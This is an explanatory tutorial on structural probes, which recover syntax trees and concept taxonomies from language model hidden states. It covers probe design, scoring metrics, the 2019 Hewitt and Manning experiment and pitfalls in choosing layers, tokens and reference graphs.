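# Recovering Knowledge Graphs from Neural Network Representations with Structural Probes

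## Hidden states, knowledge graphs and probes

A structural probe is a tool for recovering a graph from the numbers inside a neural network. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced it in 2019 to find the grammar trees of sentences, and later researchers applied it to taxonomies of concepts, family trees and metro maps. A network stores what it has computed about each word as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. If the network represents two things as related, their points may lie close together, at least along some dimensions, and the probe is a way to find those dimensions.

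### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, whose layers work in two steps, as Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, reworks the vector at each position on its own. The layer adds both results to the vector it received:

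$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. A hidden state is the vector $h_\ell$ that one token has after layer $\ell$. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states, each containing 4,096 numbers.

Attention mixes information across positions, so the same word gets different hidden states in different sentences. Hewitt's 2019 Stanford NLP blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear consecutively, but the chef is the one out of food, and the hidden state at "was" can reflect this.

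The word for a concept, such as "poodle", may split into several tokens, and each token has a hidden state at every layer, so a study of concepts has to choose a single vector to represent each concept, called its node vector. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, ran most of their models on a sentence that used the concept, kept the first token of the mention and concatenated that token's hidden states from all layers. For BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, this gives 25,600 numbers per concept. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, avoided the splitting problem by using only names that form one token, and used hidden states from one layer at a time.

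### A graph of four concepts

In its simplest definition, which the survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) associates with work from 2014 and 2015, a knowledge graph is a set of nodes that stand for entities and edges that stand for relationships between them. Usually the edges have a direction and a label. Take four concepts and three edges:

- dog → *is a kind of* → animal
- cat → *is a kind of* → animal
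- poodle → *is a kind of* → dog

Each line is a triple made up of a head, a relation and a tail, the terms used in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024). The direction of the relation matters, since a poodle is a dog but a dog need not be a poodle. The more general concept in such a pair is the hypernym of the other. "Dog" is a hypernym of "poodle", and so is the even more general "animal".

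The path length between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, ignoring edge direction. A node's depth is the number of edges between it and the top of the tree.

| | animal | dog | cat | poodle | depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| poodle | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

These path lengths and depths determine the whole tree. As Stanford NLP's post points out, joining every pair of nodes at distance 1 recovers the edges, and the depths then show which end of each edge is the upper one. The edge labels are still missing, but they aren't needed while there is only one relation. If we added a second relation, such as (dog, *chases*, cat), the distances alone would not show which relation each edge represents. The new edge would also shorten the distance between dog and cat to 1 and create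 a loop, so the graph would no longer be a tree.

Real reference graphs, which supply the right answers in a probing study, can be far larger. WordNet, a dictionary-like graph that people compiled by hand, has about 117,000 nodes.

### Training and scoring a probe

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from the hidden states of a frozen network. Frozen means that the network's own weights stay as they are. The researcher runs the network over many inputs, stores the hidden states, attaches the correct label to each, and fits the probe to those examples. In the linear case the probe computes

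$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $g$ a fixed function that turns the result into, say, a probability. Training changes only $W$ and $b$. A structural probe takes pairs of vectors and predicts the path length between their nodes, but the procedure is the same.

The probe then has to work on data it did not train on, and studies differ in what they count as new data. Aspillaga and colleagues split WordNet 70/15/15 into training, validation and test concepts with no overlap even in wording, so if "house" was in the training set, "home" and "residence" were too. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, trained probes to estimate statistics about US counties and split the data by state, so no test county came from the same state as a training county. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested on 50 graphs not used in training,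 though in their main experiments these graphs drew on the same pool of 13 names as the training graphs. They tested new names separately, and success there is stronger evidence than success on new arrangements of familiar names.

Three scores come up again and again in this literature.

**Spearman correlation** compares two rankings, so it measures whether a probe orders distances correctly, regardless of their scale. Suppose a probe puts poodle at distance 0.4 from dog, 0.9 from animal and 5.0 from cat, while the true path lengths are 1, 2 and 3. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is right, even though every value is wrong. Swapping the probe's first two values would lower the correlation to 0.5, and fully reversing the order would lower it to −1.

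**F1** suits yes-or-no output, such as a list of proposed edges. Let "is a kind of" hold across several steps, so that the small graph contains four true pairs, including poodle and animal. A probe proposes five pairs and gets three right. Its precision, the share of proposals that are correct, is 3/5. Its recall, the share of true pairs that it found, is 3/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

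$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

On a test set with equally many related and unrelated pairs, a probe that labels every pair as related has precision 0.5 and recall 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Aspillaga and colleagues report F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.84 on a balanced test set, only 0.10 to 0.17 higher than this trivial strategy.

**AUC**, or AUROC, is for probes that output a graded score with no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, adapted from the definition that *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives for correct and incorrect answers. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If two true edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true edge scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is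 0.75.

### Why not just ask the model?

One could build a knowledge graph by asking the model questions such as "Is a poodle a kind of dog?" and recording its replies. This is laborious for a whole graph. The WordNet excerpt that Aspillaga and colleagues tried to rebuild has 46 concepts, which make 1,035 pairs to ask about, while a probe needs only 46 node vectors. A more serious problem is that the replies, and therefore the graph, depend partly on how the questions are worded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased questions on facts and mathematics to 13 models, the strongest of them from the GPT-4.1 generation, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong answers, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting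 answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found the same sensitivity in frontier models on multiple-choice tests.

A prompt can also lead a model to give a false answer even when the true one can be recovered from its hidden states. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) stated a falsehood twice ("The capital city of England is Oslo") and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. They used 11,891 such prompts, all about facts that GPT-J gets right without the repeated falsehood. The true answer was the model's top prediction 2% of the time, but a linear map applied to the hidden state at the subject ("England" in this example) ranked it first 54% of the time.

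*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence without any baiting. It compared rankings of candidate answers to about 1,700 factual questions, using either the model's output probabilities or a linear probe on its hidden states. The probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often, by a relative 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Buckmann and colleagues found that a linear model on hidden states beat written answers mainly on obscure statistics, such as the share of a county's mortgages at least 90 days overdue. For population, the written answers did as well or better.

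These comparisons favour the probe somewhat, because it has been trained on labelled examples and the model has to answer without them. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much this can matter. They gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid, and it answered YES to every one. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for the tokens YES and NO just before answering had an AUC of 0.89. The model ranked the conclusions quite well but had its threshold in the wrong place, and moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, the probe's AUC advantage over this score difference shrank to 0.008. Hidden states can therefore hold more information than a reply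 reveals, but the fair comparison for a probe is with the model's full output probabilities, and its advantage over them may be small.

### Learned graphs and described graphs

One of the two kinds of graph that papers report finding in a model's hidden states is a learned graph, which consists of relations the model could only have picked up in training. When Aspillaga and colleagues fed a model a sentence containing "poodle", the sentence did not have to mention dogs or animals. If the node vector for "poodle" still has the right relation to the one for "dog", that relation must have come from the model's training or the probe's.

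A described graph is one that the prompt spells out. Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote texts such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." They generated the layouts artificially, so a model could not have learned them in training and had to work them out from the text. They also described each graph in many ways, shuffling the sentences and the order of the names within them, so that word order would not reveal the layout.

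When a probe fails to find a relation in a learned graph, the training text may never have taught that relation. A described graph is given in the prompt, so a failure there suggests that the model did not combine the information, or combined it in a form that the probe cannot detect. Success on one kind of graph does not imply success on the other, since a model could be good at tracking family trees it has just read about and still have a poor taxonomy of dogs. The two graphs are easiest to confuse when a prompt states things that are also true in the world. If the text begins "A poodle is a dog" and the probe then finds that edge, we cannot tell which graph it came from.

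### What a probe's success establishes

In a 2019 Stanford NLP post, Hewitt cautioned that probing answers only a stand-in for the question of whether a model learned some phenomenon: "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?"

The structure recovered from a model can depend on the probe. Aspillaga and colleagues could not recover WordNet's structure with a linear map, but got usable results on the same models with a small network of 384 hidden units. A low score also doesn't show that the information is missing, because the model may encode it in a form that a linear map can't extract. Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J could correctly name the chief executives of 69 companies, yet none of the linear maps they tried reproduced the model's own answers for more than 6% of them.

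A probe may predict human-supplied labels correctly even if the model did not learn the relation, because it may rely on something else in the hidden states that correlates with the labels. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that actually detects word frequency. The same could happen with depth in a taxonomy. "Animal" is a more common word than "poodle", so a probe that detects word frequency would place many concepts at roughly the right level without the hidden states encoding the taxonomy. A flexible enough probe can also learn the task by itself from its training labels.

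Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe will find this as readily as information that affects the output. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the hidden states while the model is running and see whether its answer changes.

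## How the distance and depth probes work

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed their probe for dependency trees, which join each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an edge joins "chef" and "was", although five words stand between them. Path length and depth are defined as in the tree of four concepts, but the nodes are words and the top of the tree, or root, is the sentence's central word.

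BERT and similar models never receive such trees in training. Hewitt and Manning asked whether the models' hidden states nevertheless contain the trees, in the sense that distances between the words' vectors match path lengths in the tree. They expected a match only after applying a linear map to the vectors, because a network must store much about a word besides its grammatical position, and the map could shrink or discard that other information.

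### The distance probe

The whole probe is one matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and $m$ columns. Here $m$ is the length of a hidden state, and $k$ is the probe rank, the number of dimensions of the space into which $B$ maps the hidden states. The predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big) = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

The distance probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the difference by $B$, and adds up the squares of the $k$ resulting numbers.

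Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, with animal at (0, 0, 7), dog at (1, 0, 2) and poodle at (1, 1, 9), and that the third number had nothing to do with taxonomy. It would still dominate the raw squared distances, which are 26 between animal and dog, 50 between dog and poodle, and only 6 between animal and poodle. The two concepts that are furthest apart in the tree look closest. The matrix

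$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

keeps the first two numbers and drops the third. The squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, which are the path lengths. In a real probe each row of $B$ can be a weighted mixture of all the numbers in the hidden state.

Training looks for the $B$ that makes predicted distances match path lengths as closely as possible:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\, d_s(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \,\Big|$$

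The outer sum runs over the training sentences, $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, and $d_s(i,j)$ is the path length between words $i$ and $j$ in its tree. The inner sum has 1,600 pairs for a 40-word sentence and 100 for a 10-word sentence, so dividing by $|s|^2$ keeps long sentences from outweighing short ones. The formula in Stanford NLP's post omits the absolute value, but without it the sum would have no minimum, because larger predicted distances would always lower it.

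Hewitt and Manning fitted $B$ by gradient descent, in batches of 20 sentences and for at most 40 passes through the data. Whenever the error on a separate development set failed to reach a new low, they divided the learning rate by ten. If a model split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. They used the same $B$ for every sentence, so their hypothesis requires the same dimensions to encode the trees of all sentences.

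The formula ensures that predicted distances are never negative and that anything a layer adds equally to every word's vector cancels in the subtraction. It also makes the distance from $i$ to $j$ equal to the distance from $j$ to $i$, so the distance carries no direction. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) point out in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that you therefore can't tell "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat" in the probe's space.

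One can also describe the probe without a second space. If $A = B^{\top}B$, then

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = (h_i-h_j)^{\top}A\,(h_i-h_j)$$

The $m \times m$ matrix $A$ defines a distance between the original hidden states in which some directions count for more than others and some may not count at all. Many matrices $B$ share the same $A$, because rotating all the mapped points together changes $B$ but not the distances. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) factored the matrix as $B = UDV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect and $D$ rescales each axis, and showed that $U$ drops out of the distance formula. A distance probe therefore rotates or reflects the hidden states, then stretches or shrinks them along each axis, in some cases to zero.

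### The depth probe

The depth probe has its own matrix $B$, which Hewitt and Manning trained separately so that the squared length of a mapped vector equals the word's depth:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\Big|\, \mathrm{depth}_s(i) - \lVert Bh_i\rVert^2 \,\Big|$$

As in the concept tree, the depths supply the edge directions that the distances lack.

A depth is a distance from a fixed point, the origin of the mapped space. The root has depth 0, so $B$ has to map the root of every sentence close to the origin, whereas a distance probe works equally well wherever the tree lies in that space. This may make depth probes more fragile. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of a reasoning model as it traced paths through small binary trees with one or two levels below the root, then tested them on trees with three or four. Predicted distances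 still correlated strongly with the true ones, but the correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest the same explanation, that depth needs a stable reference to the root. Their depth probe measured depth along a single direction instead of as a squared length, so the result may not apply exactly to Hewitt and Manning's version.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but they left open why. Within months, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) answered the question in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* with a construction that works for any tree. The root sits at the origin, and each edge has its own unit vector, perpendicular to those of all the other edges. A node's position is the sum of the edge vectors on the path from the root to that node.

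The tree of four concepts has three edges, so it needs three dimensions. Let the edge from animal to dog be (1, 0, 0), the edge from animal to cat be (0, 1, 0), and the edge from dog to poodle be (0, 0, 1).

| Concept | Position | Squared length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| poodle | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The path from cat to poodle goes through animal and dog and has three edges. The squared distance between their positions is

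$$\lVert (0,1,0)-(1,0,1)\rVert^2 = (-1)^2 + 1^2 + (-1)^2 = 3$$

Any two nodes $n$ edges apart are separated by $n$ perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is $n$. Because the root is at the origin, the squared length of each node's vector equals the node's depth, so in this ideal case one matrix could serve both probes.

Unsquared distances cannot fit a tree exactly if any node has three or more neighbours. For example, if a node X is joined to three leaves P, Q and R, each leaf should be at distance 1 from X and 2 from each other leaf. P and Q can be 2 apart only if they are on opposite sides of X on a straight line. The same is true of P and R, so Q and R must be the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Adding dimensions does not help. The small concept tree does not have this problem because, without edge directions, it is a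 chain (cat, animal, dog, poodle), which fits on a line. Adding "horse" under "animal" would make an exact fit impossible.

The best one can do with three leaves is to spread them 120 degrees apart, which leaves each pair $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ apart instead of 2. More leaves make the crowding worse. Among $k$ leaves at distance 1 from the centre, some pair is always at most

$$\sqrt{2 + \frac{2}{k-1}}$$

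apart, and this limit falls towards $\sqrt{2}$ as $k$ grows. At $\sqrt{2}$ the leaves are at right angles and the squared distance is exactly 2, as it should be. Coenen and colleagues used this bound to show that for any power below 2, some star-shaped tree has no exact embedding. For powers above 2 an embedding always exists, but they knew of no simple description of its shape.

The construction also works approximately with random vectors, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. If each node sits at its parent's position plus a random vector of length about 1, the squared distances between nodes are close to the path lengths, provided that the space has many more dimensions than the tree has nodes. Google PAIR notes in a companion article to the paper that placing a node this way requires information only about its parent, not the rest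 of the tree. A network could therefore plausibly arrive at this geometry, though this isn't evidence that BERT builds its trees this way.

BERT's trees only roughly match the ideal, in which every edge has a squared length of 1 in the probe's space. Coenen and colleagues found averages between about 1.2 and 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. Prepositions were also closer than they should be to words they shared no edge with. Google PAIR suggests that the edge lengths may vary because of how far apart the words are in the sentence, or because BERT's version of the tree gives different relations different weights.

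Squaring is unnecessary if an approximate fit is enough. Dawes and colleagues trained their probe on plain distance and still got high correlations, although their two-level trees contain nodes with three neighbours and so cannot be embedded exactly under plain distance. Hewitt and Manning also note that one can take the square root of the predictions after training. This changes the values but not their order, and the next step uses only the order.

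### From distances to a tree

A probe's predicted distances are never exact, so one can't recover the tree by joining all pairs at distance 1. Hewitt and Manning instead computed the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all the nodes without loops at the smallest total distance. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) uses Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from closest to furthest and joins each pair unless a route between the two nodes already exists. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes Prim's algorithm, which starts from one node and repeatedly adds the shortest edge from the tree to a node outside it. Both algorithms give the same tree if no two distances are equal.

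Suppose a probe made these predictions for the four concepts:

| Pair | Predicted squared distance | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| animal, dog | 0.8 | 1 |
| dog, poodle | 1.1 | 1 |
| animal, poodle | 1.2 | 2 |
| animal, cat | 1.3 | 1 |
| dog, cat | 2.4 | 2 |
| cat, poodle | 2.9 | 3 |

Kruskal's algorithm joins animal to dog and dog to poodle. It skips animal and poodle because they are already connected through dog, then joins animal to cat, which connects all four concepts. The resulting tree is correct, even though the probe placed poodle closer to animal than it placed cat. A distance threshold could not have produced this tree, because any threshold that includes the edge between animal and cat also includes the false edge between animal and poodle. If a depth probe predicts 0.1 for animal, 0.9 for dog, 1.2 for cat and 1.6 for poodle, pointing each edge from the smaller value to the larger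 gives every edge the correct direction.

The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true edges that the predicted tree contains, ignoring edge directions and grammatical labels. If the probe had attached cat to dog instead of animal, two of the three edges would be right and the UUAS would be 67%.

Since only the order of the distances matters here, a probe can get an edge's length wrong and still recover the edge. In BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues measured an average squared length of about 2.5 for edges inside fixed expressions such as "as well as", which made them among the longest they measured. Yet *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe on the smaller BERT-base recovers these edges more reliably than almost any others.

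Computing a minimum spanning tree always produces a tree, even from random vectors, so getting a tree is not evidence that the representations encode syntax. The evidence is how many of the tree's edges are correct, compared with how many one could get from representations that contain no syntax. If the reference graph has loops, the tree will necessarily miss some of the graph's edges.

### The 2019 experiment

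Hewitt and Manning took their sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of Wall Street Journal text with grammatical annotation. Excluding punctuation, Vigneaux and colleagues counted about 800,000 edges in the standard training set and 47,000 in the test set. Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base, BERT-large and ELMo, an earlier network whose recurrent layers process a sentence word by word in both directions.

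They compared the results with four baselines, which contain information that would help a parser but should not contain the trees themselves:

- The linear chain joins each word to the next one and uses no network at all.
- ELMo layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors before any context comes in. They don't even contain word positions, so two occurrences of "the" in a sentence have the same vector.
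- The decay baseline replaces each word's vector with a weighted average over the whole sentence, in which a word's weight halves with each further step of distance.
- The random network passes ELMo's layer 0 vectors through a recurrent layer whose weights are random. It has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but none of the training.

| | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
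|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decay | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The correlations are Spearman correlations, averaged over sentences of 5 to 50 words. "Root found" is the share of sentences in which the depth probe gave the root the smallest depth.

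The linear chain gets a UUAS of 48.9% using only word order, because nearly half of the edges in these trees join neighbouring words. The random network scores 11 points higher, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees mostly departed from the chain in simple ways. The fairest comparison is between this network and ELMo layer 1, which differ only in training. ELMo layer 1 scores 17 points higher. BERT had no random counterpart among the baselines, so its 23-point lead over the random network reflects differences in both training and architecture.

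A UUAS of 82.5% means three or four wrong edges in a sentence with 20. Some kinds of edges are wrong more often than others. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B in 2025 and found that they tend to link words that are close together. In simple artificial sentences, moving the subject and verb three words apart lowered the probe's accuracy on that edge by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for edges deep in the tree, and at depth 10 the probe was about as accurate as the raw hidden states without a probe. The predictability of the words had little effect. Overall, the probes were still far more accurate than either the raw hidden states or the chain. Vigneaux and colleagues scored each grammatical relation separately and found the lowest scores for edges that link two clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the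 cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

If each concept in a taxonomy comes from its own sentence, no word order connects the concepts, so the bias towards neighbouring words matters less. It is a bigger concern when a prompt describes a whole graph, because related names often appear next to each other.

The 2019 scores have held up on other models, and they haven't risen with model size. On the Penn Treebank's development set, Vigneaux and colleagues got a UUAS of 81.5% for BERT-base, 77.6% for GPT-2 and 78.3% for the much larger GPT-J-6B. The GPT models may score lower than BERT-base because they process text from left to right, so a word's hidden state can't reflect later words. But ModernBERT, which processes text in both directions, scored lowest of the five ordinary models at 76.2%. Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a model whose developers had scrambled the word order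 of its training sentences. With the same probe and the same probe training data, it scored only 9.3%, well below the linear chain, so a probe of this kind evidently can't build the trees from just any hidden states.

### How many dimensions the trees take up

In the main experiment $B$ was square, so a probe on BERT-large had 1,024 × 1,024 entries, about a million. Hewitt and Manning then restricted $k$ to see how many dimensions were needed to recover the trees. UUAS rose with $k$ up to 64 or 128 and then stopped rising. At $k = 64$ the probe has 65,536 entries and maps a hidden state from 1,024 dimensions to 64. UUAS stopped rising at about the same $k$ for ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large, which Hewitt and Manning found curious but did not explain.

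The squared-distance construction offers a partial explanation. An exact embedding needs one dimension per edge, so a 50-word sentence needs 49, and 64 dimensions are enough for all but very long sentences. The explanation is only partial because a single $B$ has to work for every sentence, and an approximate tree may need fewer dimensions than an exact one.

Limisiewicz and Mareček measured the same thing in another way, on BERT-large and a corpus of web text. In their version of the probe, most of the scaling factors went to zero during training even without a penalty. The distance probe kept 189 of the 1,024 axes and reached a Spearman correlation of 0.842. With a penalty on the scaling factors, it reached 0.835 with 76 axes and 0.784 with 21. The depth probe needed far fewer axes, reaching a correlation of 0.858 with 137 axes and 0.822 with one. Both results fit the idea that a tree occupies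 a small part of the hidden state and leaves the rest free for other information. In 2024, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a probe extended to predict the type of each relation as well worked best on Llama-2-7B at about 128 dimensions.

### What Hewitt and Manning claimed

Hewitt and Manning concluded that ELMo and BERT embed entire syntax trees implicitly in their vector geometry. This claim is stronger than saying that a probe can identify each word's parent, because it requires a single linear map that places every pair of words in every sentence at roughly the right distance. They also argued that the probe doesn't simply learn to parse from its training data, since it did much worse than the linear chain on ELMo layer 0 and only slightly better than the chain on the decay baseline. Other researchers have disputed that argument, partly by comparing the probe with a parser of similar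 size.

Hewitt and Manning tested one strict hypothesis about the shape of the space and ruled syntactic knowledge in any broader sense out of scope. Their reviewers pointed out that one could instead train a probe to find each word's parent directly, as a parser does. Hewitt and Manning agreed, and added that a deep neural network used as a probe would almost certainly recover the trees more accurately. They also saw a practical advantage in distances. Linguists disagree about which word should head a prepositional phrase, for example, and a model could follow either convention while keeping roughly the same overall structure.

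They suggested that the probe might help find other kinds of graph in any neural representation of language. The formula isn't specific to grammar, so applying it to another graph only requires replacing the sentence tree's path lengths with that graph's. Limisiewicz and Mareček did this with WordNet's hypernym tree, for the nouns and verbs within each sentence. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the probe to WordNet's entire noun graph, with more than 35,000 sets of words. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the predicted distances had a Spearman correlation of up to 0.82 with the true ones for sentence trees, but only 0.41 for the noun graph.

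## From hidden states to a list of concept relations

For a sentence, the words supply the nodes, and one run of the model supplies all their hidden states. A taxonomy or a family tree has no text of its own, so the researcher has to choose one and decide where in it to read each concept. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Pick the reference graph and decide which pairs count as related.
2. Find or write text that mentions every concept.
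3. Run the model on the text, and choose the layer and token position to read.
4. If a name covers several tokens, combine their hidden states into one node vector.
5. Split the concepts into training, validation and test sets.
6. Train the probe on related and unrelated pairs.
7. Decode the probe's output for the test concepts into a list of edges.
8. Score the list against the reference graph.

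A poor choice at any of the first six steps can raise or lower the final score for reasons unrelated to how the model represents the graph.

### Choosing the reference graph

The probe learns its distances from the reference graph, so its score depends on that graph as well as on the model. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues measured this in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* by fitting the same probe to two versions of the grammar trees for the same sentences. Universal Dependencies (UD) joins content words directly. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) routes many of these links through function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the root and joins it directly to "room". SUD makes "has" the root and connects "chased" to "room" through "from".

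They trained Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes on multilingual BERT and on ELMo models for 13 languages, and measured the share of words attached to the right parent. On BERT, scores for UD were on average 3 points higher than for SUD at layer 7, and 4 points higher when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. UD's lead exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. The results for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish favoured SUD, mostly in BERT's first four and last two layers.

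UD's lead over SUD may partly reflect the shape of its trees rather than how BERT represents grammar. Structural probes lose accuracy on deep edges, and UD trees are shallower. The longest path from root to leaf averages 4.2 edges in UD and 5.9 in SUD, and in Japanese the figures are 4.4 and 8.2. UD's lead was larger in languages whose trees gained more height in SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. Training set size does not explain the gap, since cutting every set to the size of the smallest barely changed it. UD also does not seem to be easier to parse in general, since a full parser built on BERT did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% and 89.6%).

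The same problem arises with concepts. WordNet puts several levels between "dog" and "animal", including "canine" and "carnivore", but the tree of four concepts connects them with a single edge. Both graphs are correct, but a probe trained on WordNet has to place the two concepts much further apart. A low score could mean that the model groups animals into fewer levels than WordNet does, rather than that it has no taxonomy.

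### Where to read each concept

Recovering a learned graph requires sentences that mention the concepts without revealing their relations. Aspillaga and colleagues used WordNet's definitions, in which annotators had marked the sense of the words. The marked words covered only 34,371 of WordNet's roughly 117,000 concepts, which limited the graph to those concepts. Definitions may also reveal the relations. A definition of "poodle" is likely to contain "dog", so the node vector for "dog" could come from a description of a poodle and resemble the vector for "poodle" for that reason. Using the same neutral sentence for every concept would avoid this.

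With described graphs, the problem is instead that related names appear closer together in the text than unrelated ones, because a description of a family gives who is whose mother but not who is unrelated to whom. The probe's bias towards linking neighbouring words could therefore produce what looks like a family tree. That bias is strong on grammar trees. In all five ordinary models that Vigneaux and colleagues tested, the share of edges recovered fell steeply as the distance between the linked words grew over the first few words, then levelled off.

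In their 2026 study of described graphs, Diego-Simón and colleagues dealt with this by listing all the entities again after the description, in a fixed order, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?" They took the node vectors from this list, where how far apart two names are doesn't depend on their relation. The list also suits a left-to-right model like Llama, because every name in it comes after the whole description.

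Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version in *LLMs Think with DAGs* to probe graphs of reasoning steps. They ran the model once per node, on the full problem followed by only that node's statement, so every node vector comes from the same place in the text. Neither method removes all traces of position, because attention can carry forward information about which names appeared together.

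The choice of layer also matters. Diego-Simón and colleagues got their best results from layers 12 to 15 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B, and Zhong and colleagues from around layer 25 of the 40 in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The researcher should pick the layer on validation data, because choosing the best of 32 or 40 test scores overstates how well the probe works. Concatenating all layers avoids the choice but makes it easier for the probe to memorise labels. A linear probe on BERT-large's 25,600 concatenated numbers can in general fit any set of labels on up to 25,600 concepts. Aspillaga and colleagues found no benefit from concatenation on this model, with an F1 of 0.818 for all layers and 0.819 for the best single layer.

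### Several tokens, one vector

If a tokenizer splits "poodle" into "pood" and "le", using only the first token's hidden state works for a model like BERT, which reads in both directions. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at "pood" is computed without "le". This may partly explain why GPT-2 scored lowest of the models that use context in Aspillaga and colleagues' study, which kept only first tokens.

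Averaging the token vectors uses the whole name. Hewitt and Manning did this, and Zhong and colleagues averaged over entire statements. Vigneaux and colleagues weighted each token by which characters of the word it covers, because the treebank and the model split the text differently. But the average of several different vectors is shorter than their typical length, so names with more tokens tend to end up closer to the origin. Specific concepts often have long names, so a depth probe, which measures vector length, could detect the number of tokens in a name and appear to have found the concept's level in the taxonomy.

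Using only single-token names, as Diego-Simón and colleagues did, avoids both problems at the cost of excluding most rare concepts.
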